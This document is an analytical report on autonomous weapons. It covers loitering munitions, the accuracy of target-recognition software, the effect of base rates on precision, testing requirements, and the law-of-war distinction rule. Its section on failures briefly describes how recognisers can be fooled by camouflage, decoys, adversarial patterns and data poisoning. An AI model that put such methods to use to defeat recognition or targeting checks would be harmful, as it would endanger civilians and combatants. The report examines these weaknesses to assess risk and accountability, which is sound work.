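4. Matching: software compares each object with the library and scores how well it fits.
5. Threshold: if the score exceeds a set level, say 0.9, the munition treats the object as a target. Otherwise it moves on or takes another look.
6. Attack or stop: the munition dives on the target. If it reaches its time limit first, it destroys itself, lands or flies home.

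A higher threshold means fewer attacks on harmless objects but more missed launchers. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90 per cent chance that the truck is a launcher only if testers have checked the scores against real results.

The risk of attacking something harmless also grows with the size of the search area. Suppose a seeker mistakes a harmless object for a launcher once in every 1,000 square kilometres. In a search area of 160 square kilometres with no launcher in it, the munition has about a 15 per cent chance of attacking something harmless. With the same seeker and threshold, the chance rises to about 47 per cent in an area four times as large.

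Searching weapons differ from ordinary homing missiles mainly in how long they can fly. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) compares two weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile can fly 90 km at more than 1,200 km/h, so it flies for about four and a half minutes, and its crew has to aim it at a particular radar. Israel's Harpy can fly 500 km at no more than 185 km/h, which gives it at least 2.7 hours to look for a radar that nobody has found yet. The Harpy's seeker does not have to be more sophisticated than the HARM's.

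### What people decide before launch

Full automation moves several human decisions to an earlier point:

| Question | A person approves each target | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a lawful target? | An officer judges the particular object | Staff choose the target library and threshold |
| Who is nearby? | Staff check shortly before the strike | Staff pick an area and hours in which they expect no civilians |
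| Is it worth attacking? | An officer weighs this target | A commander decides for every target of that type |
| When should the attack stop? | The officer can withhold approval at any time before firing | Staff set a time limit and a boundary |

Deveraux (2026) argues in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College study, that people always control such weapons through these earlier decisions. He wants the Pentagon to specify what this requires: certified operators, a commander with explicit authority to launch, limits suited to the mission, and an investigation when something goes wrong. In one of his examples, a group of munitions watching an enemy supply road could attack only if they detected a fuel tanker or at least three vehicles together.

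These are real decisions, but they depend on forecasts. Staff who approve a kill box at noon can only estimate whether civilians will be in it at three o'clock, and their estimate becomes less reliable as the search goes on.

Staff can at least set limits that work without a radio link. Michael Carey points out in an article for the Lieber Institute that a clock and an inertial navigation system, which works out position from the aircraft's movements, keep running under jamming. But inertial navigation becomes less accurate over time. If the error could reach one kilometre by the end of the search, staff would have to draw the boundary at least a kilometre short of the nearest village.

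### The American record

The CAPTOR mine, which the Navy fielded in 1979, operated with no human supervision. It was a torpedo in a capsule anchored in deep water. Its sonar ignored surface ships and listened for submarines, and when it detected a hostile one, the capsule released the torpedo. The Navy planned to use CAPTOR to stop Soviet submarines from passing between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, explains in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that the risk was very low because there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. The Navy has since retired CAPTOR.

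The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile followed in the early 1980s. A crew fired it towards an enemy ship beyond the horizon, and if the missile did not find the ship where they expected, it searched the area the ship could have reached. That area grows quickly:

**Search area = π × (ship's speed × missile's flight time)²**

A missile travelling at 900 km/h takes half an hour to fly 450 km. In that time a ship moving at 55 km/h could travel 27.5 km in any direction, so it could be anywhere in about 2,400 square kilometres of sea. Doubling the flight time quadruples the area. That area might also contain fishing boats, merchant ships or friendly warships.

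The Navy never used the missile in combat and withdrew it in the 1990s. Paul Scharre, whom Deveraux quotes, calls it the first operational fully autonomous weapon, but says commanders hesitated to fire such expensive weapons unless they clearly knew the target. Its ability to search for targets was therefore of limited use, because crews were reluctant to fire without information that made searching largely unnecessary. The Soviet collapse also made a large battle on the open ocean less likely.

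Sensor-fuzed bombs had more success. The CBU-105 releases 40 small warheads called skeets over an area of about 460 by 150 metres, and each skeet uses laser and infrared sensors to pick out an armoured vehicle. US aircraft used it in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. No one chooses the vehicle that each skeet hits, but the Pentagon considers the bomb semi-autonomous because a person selects the group of vehicles. Scharre and Horowitz add that a crew could hardly use it any other way, because the bomb's flight is so short that dropping it without knowing where the tanks are would waste it.

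The Army fired a similar artillery shell, Sense and Destroy Armor, in the same invasion and destroyed nearly 50 vehicles with it. Brigadier General Lloyd Austin, later secretary of defense, called it "a keeper", but the Army never fully funded it. Production of the CBU-105 ended in 2016, after years of opposition to cluster munitions. Distrust of automatic targeting does not seem to have been the main problem in either case.

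#### LOCAAS

The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was the closest the United States came to fielding the munition in the valley example. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews hid their Scud launchers, drove out to fire and hid again, and US aircraft struggled to find them. The Air Force wanted a small winged munition that could search for such launchers. FlightGlobal described a 45 kg weapon with a jet engine, a laser-radar seeker and a target price of $30,000, and said it could enter production by 2004. According to CNAS, it could fly out 70 miles and then search a kill box of 62 square miles.

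In an early test, an unpowered version of LOCAAS picked out a Scud launcher among tank targets, Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. Its maker, Lockheed Martin, claimed a direct hit, but the hit was hypothetical because the weapon carried no warhead. In March 2003 a complete version searched for a target and destroyed it without help. These tests showed that LOCAAS could find a target on a range, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would treat traffic in an ordinary valley.

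Lockheed then added a two-way satellite link because, according to Andreas Parsch's *Lockheed Martin LOCAAS* (2006), an attack in which an operator could not intervene was undesirable in many situations. Aviation Week's *LOCAAS named top priority, plans data link demo* reported that LOCAAS had become the Air Force's top priority in armament development, but that its future might depend on having a "man-in-the-loop". Aerospace News' *Lockheed Martin Tests LOCAAS* (2005) reports that in a flight that October the munition travelled more than 40 nautical miles in about 15 minutes and, according to Lockheed, an operator redirected it.

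The Air Force still did not buy LOCAAS. Work writes that Pentagon leaders considered the risk of hitting the wrong target too high, especially if the search covered a larger area or lasted longer. A data link could have solved this, but it would have made a cheap weapon more expensive and given an enemy something to jam. Work was writing some 15 years later, but Lockheed's decision to add the link supports his account.

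Two other loitering weapons failed to enter service. Tacit Rainbow, an anti-radar munition from the 1980s, never got past development. The Army's Loitering Attack Munition was a small missile designed to circle over an area while its laser radar searched for targets, with a data link so an operator could take part. The Army set it aside in favour of a simpler companion missile, which it cancelled in 2010 after rising costs and misses in tests. Cost and changing plans seem to have mattered more here than fear of autonomy.

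#### LRASM

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), in US service since 2018, can route itself around air defences and use its own sensors to pick a ship out of a group when an enemy jams GPS and data links. This makes it more sophisticated than the anti-ship Tomahawk, but the Pentagon treats it as semi-autonomous because people choose the target before launch, and Scharre and Horowitz use the same criterion.

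The old Tomahawk searched until it found a suitable ship, whereas LRASM searches for one that a person has already selected. What LRASM does if it cannot find that ship isn't public. Its classification depends on this, because a missile that attacked a ship outside the selected group would be selecting its own target.

### Harpy and Kargu-2

Israel has had the Harpy, a loitering munition, since the early 1990s and has sold it to Turkey, South Korea, India and China. It circles over an area until it detects a radar signal that meets its criteria, then dives into the source. As of 2015, Scharre and Horowitz could find no other loitering munition in service that selected its own targets.

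The Harpy had an easier task than LOCAAS because it detected the distinctive signal of an air-defence radar, whereas LOCAAS had to distinguish a parked launcher from other trucks by its shape. But a radar signal does not show who is standing next to the antenna. Israel's later Harop has a camera and lets an operator choose the target.

The Turkish Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces allied with Libya's government had used it in 2020 against retreating fighters and supply convoys, and that the weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. Many news outlets took this to be the first time a weapon had attacked people on its own. According to Just Security, the manufacturer, STM, disputes that the drone acted autonomously and says an operator carries out its precision strikes.

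The panel's account is weak evidence of an autonomous attack. The panel described how the drones were programmed but did not identify a strike in which no person had selected the target. A drone can also finish an attack after losing its connection if an operator has already chosen the target. STM has an interest in denying the claim, but the evidence does not show that the Kargu-2 selected its own targets.

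### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Most of the "AI drones" in Ukraine use terminal guidance. An operator flies the drone by video, finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. Software then tracks the vehicle and steers the drone into it, even if jamming cuts the video. The operator's part often ends several hundred metres from impact, but a person has still selected the target.

Trench Art, a newsletter on military affairs, reports that this technology first spread widely on small first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2025 and reached longer-range, fixed-wing drones in 2026. Navigation has improved too. Ukraine's defence ministry describes drones that navigate without GPS by comparing roads, rivers and terrain with stored satellite images, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). A drone may therefore fly most of its route without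 a link to its operator, connect so that a person can choose the target, and then finish the attack without the link.

What a drone can do and what its users let it do are often different:

| System | What it can reportedly do | What its users permit |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | Follow and hit a marked target without a link | An operator marks the target |
| Drones in Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields | Adjust their route, prioritise targets and detonate after losing the signal | Operators chose the target groups |
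| Hornet, a loitering munition that Ukraine uses | Detect, track and engage targets autonomously | Not public |
| V2U, a Russian loitering munition | Search for and attack targets with no operator | Apparently the same |
| Early versions of the US Switchblade 600 | Pursue a selected target after losing the link | An operator flies it until the final dive |

The Hornet is the most significant case for the United States. A US Marine exercise in California in July 2026 included a Hornet launch. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Ukraine used more than 10,000 of the drones in three months and that they have a range of more than 200 km. That figure does not show in how many attacks a machine selected the target.

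Several sources suggest that full automation was still unusual. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found in June 2025 that drones with machine learning generally still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* concluded that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and engage targets on their own. One Ukrainian pilot told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting his unit had tested was "raw, unfinished tech" and did badly against vehicles moving over rough ground. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone developer said that both sides already had the capability for more independent weapons but did not use it widely. Software has improved quickly since some of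 these accounts, so they describe 2025 better than late 2026.

The best evidence of full automation concerns Russia's V2U drone. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat, and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found a computer able to run recognition software but none of the communications parts an operator would need to control the drone or approve its targets. Observers also saw V2Us select targets and fly in coordinated groups. As Russia's enemy, Ukraine has reason to publicise such findings, but missing radio equipment is much harder to explain away than a disputed sentence in a report.

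A claim that Ukraine did the same thing earlier has less support. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account of a test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Ten drones in "Terminator mode" supposedly cut their own links, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and says it does not field weapons that select and engage targets without a person.

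### US loitering munitions and drone boats

American loitering munitions roughly follow the Ukrainian pattern, in that operators reportedly still choose the targets for both the Switchblade and the Altius. Just Security found no reports that the US military had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but also no official statement ruling this out.

Less is public about boats. The Navy is buying small uncrewed boats for surveillance and attack, and one project, Whiplash, aims to produce autonomous armed jet skis. Just Security lists Whiplash among the projects that could eventually become fully autonomous weapons. For now, the boats have more basic problems with navigation and control. In a Navy test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it. The collision is little evidence of how well the boats would select targets, but they are not ready to do so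 if they cannot avoid each other.

### What a weapon does when jamming cuts the link

A weapon that loses its link can abort, continue to a target a person has already approved, or select a target itself. Designers have to choose among these before launch, because nobody can send the weapon new instructions once the link is lost.

Suppose a brigade launches 100 drones. Jamming cuts the link to 30 of them before an operator has found a target, and to another 40 after an operator has approved one. The remaining 30 keep their links. Leaving aside crashes and misses, the results would be:

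| Rule after losing the link | Drones that can attack | Attacks on targets no person approved |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | 30 | 0 |
| Continue to an approved target | 70 | 0 |
| Select a target | 100 | 30 |

In this example, terminal guidance more than doubles the number of useful drones, and a person still chooses every target. Full automation makes the last 30 drones useful as well. Jamming is therefore a very strong argument for terminal guidance, but it supports full automation only when the link fails before anyone has seen the target. This happens more often as jammers reach farther and targets lie deeper in enemy territory.

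Drones can also keep the link by trailing a thin fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, though it limits how far and how freely they can fly. The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that Russia has turned to mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay signals to one another. Neither method would much help a lone munition searching for launchers hundreds of kilometres away.

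Directive 3000.09 already addresses part of the problem by requiring weapons to finish an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended, or else to stop or get further instructions from an operator. Deveraux notes that this adds a burden where communications are poor, because a weapon that cannot contact an operator has to return or destroy itself.

### Why commanders want these weapons, and why they hesitate

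There are military arguments for full automation besides jamming. A munition already searching overhead can attack a launcher in the minutes between the launcher's arrival and its next move, which may be too little time to send pictures to a headquarters and wait for an answer. One crew can also launch far more munitions than it could supervise. Deveraux's first choice of mission is attacking air-defence radars, which are hard to find, lie deep in enemy territory and have distinctive signals. He also imagines drones circling over a road as an aerial minefield that a commander could switch off to let friendly traffic through.

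Commanders have practical reasons to be wary:

- Fratricide: friendly troops may enter the kill box after launch. Deveraux expects the first such weapons to operate far from both friendly forces and civilians for this reason.
- Recall: if a ceasefire begins an hour after launch, a munition with no link and two more hours of fuel may still attack.
- Waste: a munition that finds nothing is lost unless it can return.
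- Loss of control: munitions with the same software can all make the same mistake, and with no video or operator log, nobody may know about it. Small Wars Journal also warns that two sides' automated weapons could escalate a fight faster than people could stop it.

Cheap drones have largely removed the objection about waste. A commander who would not risk an expensive Tomahawk on a doubtful target might send 50 small drones, especially if the unused ones can fly home. But low cost doesn't prevent fratricide or make recall possible, and it leads to more mistakes because it allows more attacks. If one attack in 100 hits the wrong object, a force will probably make no such error in ten attacks but can expect about ten in 1,000.

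The benefit also depends on the war. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, expects better defences against drones to increase the need for fully autonomous weapons, but it thinks the United States is unlikely to use them against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, because one mistaken attack could widen the conflict. Senior officials would probably limit autonomous systems there to intelligence gathering and advanced mines, which is close to what the Navy accepted with CAPTOR.

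The older weapons were also easier to keep out of service. The Pentagon could stop LOCAAS by not buying it, but many of today's drones already carry the camera, computer and recognition software needed to search for targets. A unit losing most of its drones to jamming might need only a software update to let the rest choose their own targets. Small Wars Journal warns that commanders under such pressure could normalize the practice before Washington has decided whether to allow it.

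## How well machines recognise targets

Whether a weapon can safely choose its own targets depends heavily on how often its software identifies them correctly. Officials and companies tend to give one accuracy figure, such as 90 per cent. A weapon with that accuracy could nearly always attack the right vehicle or mostly attack the wrong ones, depending on what else is on the road.

### From an image to a score

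A recogniser is software that turns sensor data into a label, such as "launcher", and a score between 0 and 1. Most recent ones are neural networks, which work roughly like this:

1. Training: people draw boxes around the objects in thousands of images and label them. A program then adjusts the network's internal settings until its labels match the human ones as closely as possible.
2. Input: in the field, a camera, heat sensor or radar produces an image, which the network processes as a grid of numbers.
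3. Calculation: layer after layer combines these numbers into patterns, from simple edges up to shapes such as wheels.
4. Output: the network puts a box around each likely object and calculates a score for every label it has. The truck under the trees might get 0.7 for launcher, 0.2 for crane and 0.1 for bus.
5. Threshold: the system flags the truck if its launcher score exceeds the set level.

Engineers wrote the rules that Phalanx and Patriot use, so investigators can trace a wrong classification to a particular rule, as they did after the Tornado shootdown. Neural networks don't use hand-written rules, and Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that even a network's designers may be unable to explain how it produced an output.

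Three rates describe how well a recogniser works:

- The detection rate is the share of real targets that it flags.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged objects that are real targets.

Precision, the share of objects labelled as targets that really are targets, matters most to people near the target. It depends on the system's threshold for labelling an object as a target and on how many targets and harmless objects are in the area.

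### Why 95 per cent can mean 28 per cent

Suppose a recogniser flags 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian ones. As with Patriot's false alarms over Iraq, its precision depends on the mix of traffic:

**Precision = (detection rate × military share) ÷ (detection rate × military share + false-alarm rate × civilian share)**

For 1,000 vehicles, this gives:

| Share of vehicles that are military | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Precision |
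|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 of 500 | 25 of 500 | 95% |
| 10% | 95 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 68% |
| 2% | 19 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 28% |
| 0.2% | About 2 of 2 | About 50 of 998 | 4% |

In every row, the same software correctly classifies 95 per cent of all vehicles. But when only 2 per cent of the vehicles are military, 49 of its 68 flags are on civilian vehicles. A program that never flagged anything would be 98 per cent accurate in that case. To get precision back to 95 per cent, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

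*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls this kind of change "label shift", in which the proportions of the classes differ but each class looks the same as before. Testers who use equal numbers of tanks and cars will not notice the problem unless they recalculate precision for the place where the weapon will operate.

The recogniser would be near the bottom of the table in a city, but it might be near the top far out at sea during a naval battle, when most large ships in a search area might be warships. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson relays an argument she heard while reporting on US plans for a war in the Pacific. According to that argument, commercial ships will have had time to leave once fighting starts, so the military could treat everything in a given box of sea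 as hostile and accept a less precise algorithm.

The argument works only if the civilian ships leave. If 10 warships share the area with 100 merchant and fishing vessels, about a third of the same recogniser's flags will be wrong. Manson also heard that a weapon that misses its target at sea hits water, while one that misses in a city hits civilians. That is true of a weapon with poor aim, but a weapon that mistakes a ferry for a destroyer will hit the civilians on board.

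Ukrainian manufacturers seem to accept the point about crowded places. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times for a report carried by Air Force Times in 2026 said that an operator makes the final decision to strike. One said this was to protect civilians.

### The military's own figures

The US military has released few accuracy figures, and the best-known ones are old. Project Maven sent its first algorithm to the Middle East in December 2017 to search video from ScanEagle drones. A week after combat trials began, it was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

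Analysts in Somalia, who also received early versions, were less impressed. Manson describes their experience in Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026). The software assessed each video frame separately, so its boxes flickered on and off, and it flagged so many things that the analysts stopped using it. The Maven team sent a specialist to work with them and adjust how they used it. Later it picked out a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed. A single accuracy figure would show neither the many false alarms nor the valuable detection.

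The most quoted figure comes from an experimental Air Force recogniser, which Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021. The software had worked well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", and blamed the training data. He did not give the number of images, so the figure is rough. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article from Defense One, reports that the algorithm was 90 per cent confident in its answers, though people often retell this as an expected accuracy of 90 per cent.

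In early 2024, Bloomberg reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time. In snow, Maven's figure fell to about 30 per cent. These look like detection rates, and Bloomberg gave no false-alarm rates, so the figures don't show how many of the objects Maven flagged as tanks were something else.

Snow had been a problem since Russia's invasion in February 2022. Maven's training images came largely from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and Manson says the software was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. US staff collected new satellite images and had technology companies retrain the algorithms overnight. The retrained algorithms began to find Russian armour on the road to Kyiv. The 60 per cent figure therefore applies only to one version of Maven at one time. The current version may be much better, but the Pentagon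 has published nothing to confirm this.

Manson reports that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on board the drones that the Pentagon wanted for the Pacific. Developers showed that Maven's algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but spray on the lens of a drone boat could interrupt tracking. Part of the trouble was that the algorithms arrived late and drone makers preferred their own.

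### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent public tests come mostly from European and academic researchers, who use commercial or open models. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of detector on military footage that could not have been in the models' training data. Drones and ground cameras recorded the footage in France and Norway, where snow, rain and trees obscured the view. The best detector reached an average precision of nearly 30 per cent on both aerial and ground footage.

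Average precision is a combined score for finding objects, placing boxes accurately around them and avoiding false alarms, so a score of 30 does not mean that the detector was right 30 per cent of the time. Detectors of the same type score above 50 on everyday photographs. The researchers made the task easier than targeting by merging tanks, trucks, cars and vans into one class, "vehicle", so a detector could get a perfect score without telling a tank from a van.

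Extra training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities improved results on images taken from the air but worsened them on images taken from the ground. All the models still performed poorly on small objects in aerial images, and a truck appears small when a drone films it from a distance. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that developers still need military training data. Armed forces have such data, so their systems probably perform better than these models.

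Vision-language models, which link images with text, can classify objects without special training. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested one on 289 pictures of vehicles from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. They had cropped each picture around a vehicle, so the model did not have to find it. The model correctly named the type of vehicle, such as a military truck or self-propelled artillery, in 81 per cent of the pictures from one video, 88 per cent from another and 45 per cent from the third. The researchers attribute the differences to video quality.

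Vision-language models seem more robust than older models. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) notes that CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, handles some changes in conditions better than traditional recognisers. Its performance still drops significantly when researchers deliberately disturb the images.

### How recognisers fail

#### Unfamiliar settings

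A recogniser works less well when the images it is given differ from its training data. Engineers call this difference distribution shift, and it explains both the Air Force result and Maven's trouble in Ukraine. A small difference can be enough. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) lists road layout, types of vehicle, lighting and camera angle among the causes. The researchers used generative AI to make labelled aerial images of a new region, and detectors trained with these images scored 4 to 23 per cent better than detectors trained only on images of the old region.

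Synthetic images may help the military more than most users, because real images of military targets are scarce. Photographing a Chinese missile launcher from every side is much harder than photographing pedestrians to train a self-driving car. Larger models have not removed the need for synthetic images. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) cites recent benchmarks in which even models specialised for aerial and satellite imagery performed inconsistently when conditions changed.

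#### Decoys and camouflage

An enemy can deliberately create unfamiliar conditions. Paul Scharre describes an example in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Engineers from DARPA spent several days training a system to detect approaching people, using US Marines as subjects, and then asked eight Marines to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The system detected none of them, although a person would have spotted the box at once.

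Decoys, by contrast, are meant to attract an attack. In August 2022, The Washington Post reported that wooden copies of US rocket launchers in Ukraine had drawn at least 10 Russian cruise missiles. Russian drone operators had seen the copies on video, so decoys fool people too. Adding a heat sensor can help, since plywood does not give off heat like an engine, but decoy makers can add a heater. The danger to civilians depends mainly on where the decoy stands.

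#### Adversarial patterns

Some changes to an object's appearance fool recognition software but not people. Researchers can calculate which small alterations to an image will change a network's scores the most, and print or stick that pattern onto a real object. In one demonstration cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation, tape on a stop sign made software classify it as a speed limit sign. A similar pattern might make software classify a launcher as a crane or, in principle, a bus as a military target.

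Most of this evidence comes from laboratory work and tests on road signs. An attacker usually needs the recogniser itself or a similar one to design a good pattern, and the pattern has to work through dust and from several angles. But a cheap munition that fails to explode gives an enemy a copy to study. An enemy could also tamper with the training images, which engineers call data poisoning. The recogniser might then pass ordinary tests and fail only on the objects the enemy chose.

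#### Confidence that does not match accuracy

A recogniser is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. The Air Force recogniser was badly miscalibrated. Miscalibration is common with unfamiliar objects because many networks divide a fixed total score among the labels they have. If the labels are launcher, crane and bus, the network has to give a combine harvester one of those labels, and it may give that label a high score.

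A well-calibrated recogniser can become miscalibrated when the share of military vehicles changes. Suppose that in a test where half the vehicles are military, a score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance that a vehicle is military. The evidence in the picture then favours "military" by 9 to 1. In a city where 2 per cent of vehicles are military, the odds before seeing the picture are 1 to 49. Multiplying the two gives odds of 9 to 49, or a chance of about 16 per cent. A commander who keeps the threshold at 0.9 could be authorising attacks on vehicles that are probably civilian.

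### How many tests are enough

Suppose a company claims that its recogniser mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target no more than once in 1,000 times. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the recogniser would still have a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 trials without an error. The chance falls to 5 per cent only after about 3,000 trials. So testers need about 3,000 error-free trials to support the claim with 95 per cent confidence. As a rule of thumb:

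**Error-free trials needed = 3 ÷ claimed error rate**

One mistake along the way raises the number considerably:

| Claimed error rate | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

Collecting 3,000 independent trials is harder than collecting 3,000 images, because 3,000 frames of one parked van come closer to a single trial. The footage that Liezenga and colleagues used contains 3,316 frames from 80 videos. If each video counts as one trial, even a perfect result would support an error rate no lower than about 1 in 27.

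Test images can also be too similar to the training images, as in MSTAR, a standard set of radar images for target recognition. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes a version in which the training images show each object from an angle of 17 degrees and the test images from 15 degrees. The test set has close to 3,000 images but only 11 objects, with one serial number for each type. A high score shows that software can recognise the same T-72 tank from nearly the same angle, but not that it can recognise any T-72 in a wood.

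The result also holds only for conditions like those in the test. Ten types of vehicle, five kinds of weather, four viewing angles, four kinds of cover and five landscapes make 4,000 combinations. Testing each combination 3,000 times would take 12 million trials. Testers can reduce this number by concentrating on the most likely and most dangerous combinations, and by simulating some of them. But they cannot list every combination in advance, and Alblas and colleagues accept that testing every possible input is not feasible. To help testers find weaknesses faster, Alblas and colleagues tried using vision-language models to sort a recogniser's mistakes into groups, such as pictures taken in snow. The method found problems they had planted in pictures of dogs, but its descriptions of groups of military images overlapped too much for it to replace human testers.

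War brings changes that no test range can reproduce, because the enemy sees which vehicles survive and copies them. In *Bounded Autonomy*, the human-factors researcher Jan Maarten Schraagen compares this problem with the testing of self-driving cars. Developers tested the cars mostly in sunny California and Arizona, and success in those good conditions did not show that they could cope elsewhere. A recogniser retrained for a software update may also make new mistakes. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks argues that generative models change so often that testing once before fielding is obsolete.

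Monitoring in the field can make up for some of this. Software can compare incoming images with the training data and raise an alarm when they differ too much. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* points out that the software also has to do this quickly, on the small computer the aircraft carries. If nobody were supervising the weapon, designers would have to make it break off its attack at every alarm, and it might then turn back just because the ground looked unfamiliar, for example under snow.

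### How people compare

People also make mistakes, so a fair test of a recognition system would compare it with soldiers doing the same job. Such comparisons are rare. In the Bloomberg figures, soldiers failed to identify about one tank in six, and Maven about two in five.

In a newer comparison using civilian traffic, *Front-to-Back* (Mots'oehli and Babeli, 2026) tested how well 25 people and seven vision-language models could match a vehicle seen from the front with the same vehicle seen later from behind. The same problem arises when a drone loses sight of a truck behind a building. When the picture was cropped to the vehicle, people were right 92.2 per cent of the time and the best model 76.6 per cent. When the whole scene was shown, people improved slightly to 94 per cent, but the models generally did worse. Soldiers under fire or at the end of a 12-hour shift would probably do less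 well than the people in this study.

Plenty of evidence shows that people misidentify targets in combat, but it seldom gives an error rate. Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in battle in the 1991 Gulf War. Nobody knows how many correct identifications troops made, so the figure cannot be compared with a recogniser's false-alarm rate. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* adds that automation can reduce human errors while introducing new kinds. A tired soldier may mistake a distant van for an armoured car, but is unlikely to do so because of tape on its door, as a machine might.

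Whether a soldier or software is more useful also depends on the task. Suppose one image in ten contains a tank. A soldier who reviews 1,000 images and identifies 84 per cent of the tanks finds 84. Software that processes 10,000 images and identifies 60 per cent finds 600. The software is far more useful for searching, provided a person checks its results. If a weapon attacks whatever it flags, without that check, its false-alarm rate matters much more than the number of images it can process.

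### What a correct label does not settle

None of these figures measures whether an attack would be right. The Decoder traces the Minab school strike to outdated databases. Even a system that recognised buildings perfectly would have found the building where the database placed it. Schraagen makes a related point about driving, where detecting a cyclist is often easier than working out from a glance whether the cyclist will stop.

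The footage from France and Norway contains 5,414 boxes labelled "person". That label would apply equally to an enemy soldier, a farmer and a wounded man, though the law of war treats them differently. Recognising a tank also does not settle whether it is lawful to attack the crew climbing out of it, because they may be surrendering.

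## Whether full automation can satisfy the distinction rule

Recognition software classifies people and objects by appearance, but their status under the law of war depends on what they are, how the objects are being used and whether the people are still fighting. Someone or something has to determine that status before a weapon fires. Lawyers and roboticists have argued since the 2000s about whether an unsupervised weapon must do this itself or whether a commander can do enough of this before launch.

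### The rule and who has to follow it

The fullest statement of the rule is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, publishes the text as *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977). Article 48 requires the parties to a war to distinguish "at all times" between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives. Other articles supply the detail:

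- Article 50 defines a civilian by exclusion, as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or a few related groups.
- Article 51 protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". It also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, such as those that nobody directs at a specific military objective or that use a weapon nobody can direct at one.
- Article 52 limits attacks to military objectives. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time.
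- Article 57 contains the precautions, including the duty to do "everything feasible" to verify a target.

The United States signed the Protocol in 1977 but never ratified it, while 175 states had ratified it by June 2025, according to *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The lack of ratification matters less for the basic rule of distinction than for the details, because distinction is also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The United States accepts the customary rule but not every article of the Protocol.

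The Pentagon's Law of War Manual says the distinction rule binds people, since an object cannot have a duty. A weapon therefore does not have to determine whether its target is lawful, but the person using it has to comply with the rule. The Manual adds that this person may need to take more care when a weapon has more sophisticated autonomous functions. Directive 3000.09 follows the same approach. It requires those who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to use "appropriate care" and obey the law of war, according to the extract in the ICRC's *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons*.

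Few critics dispute that only people can have legal duties, but critics disagree about how much a person must know about each target to fulfil those duties.

### When a target's status is unclear

Under the Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. If there is doubt about whether troops are using a house, school or place of worship, an attacker must presume that they are not.

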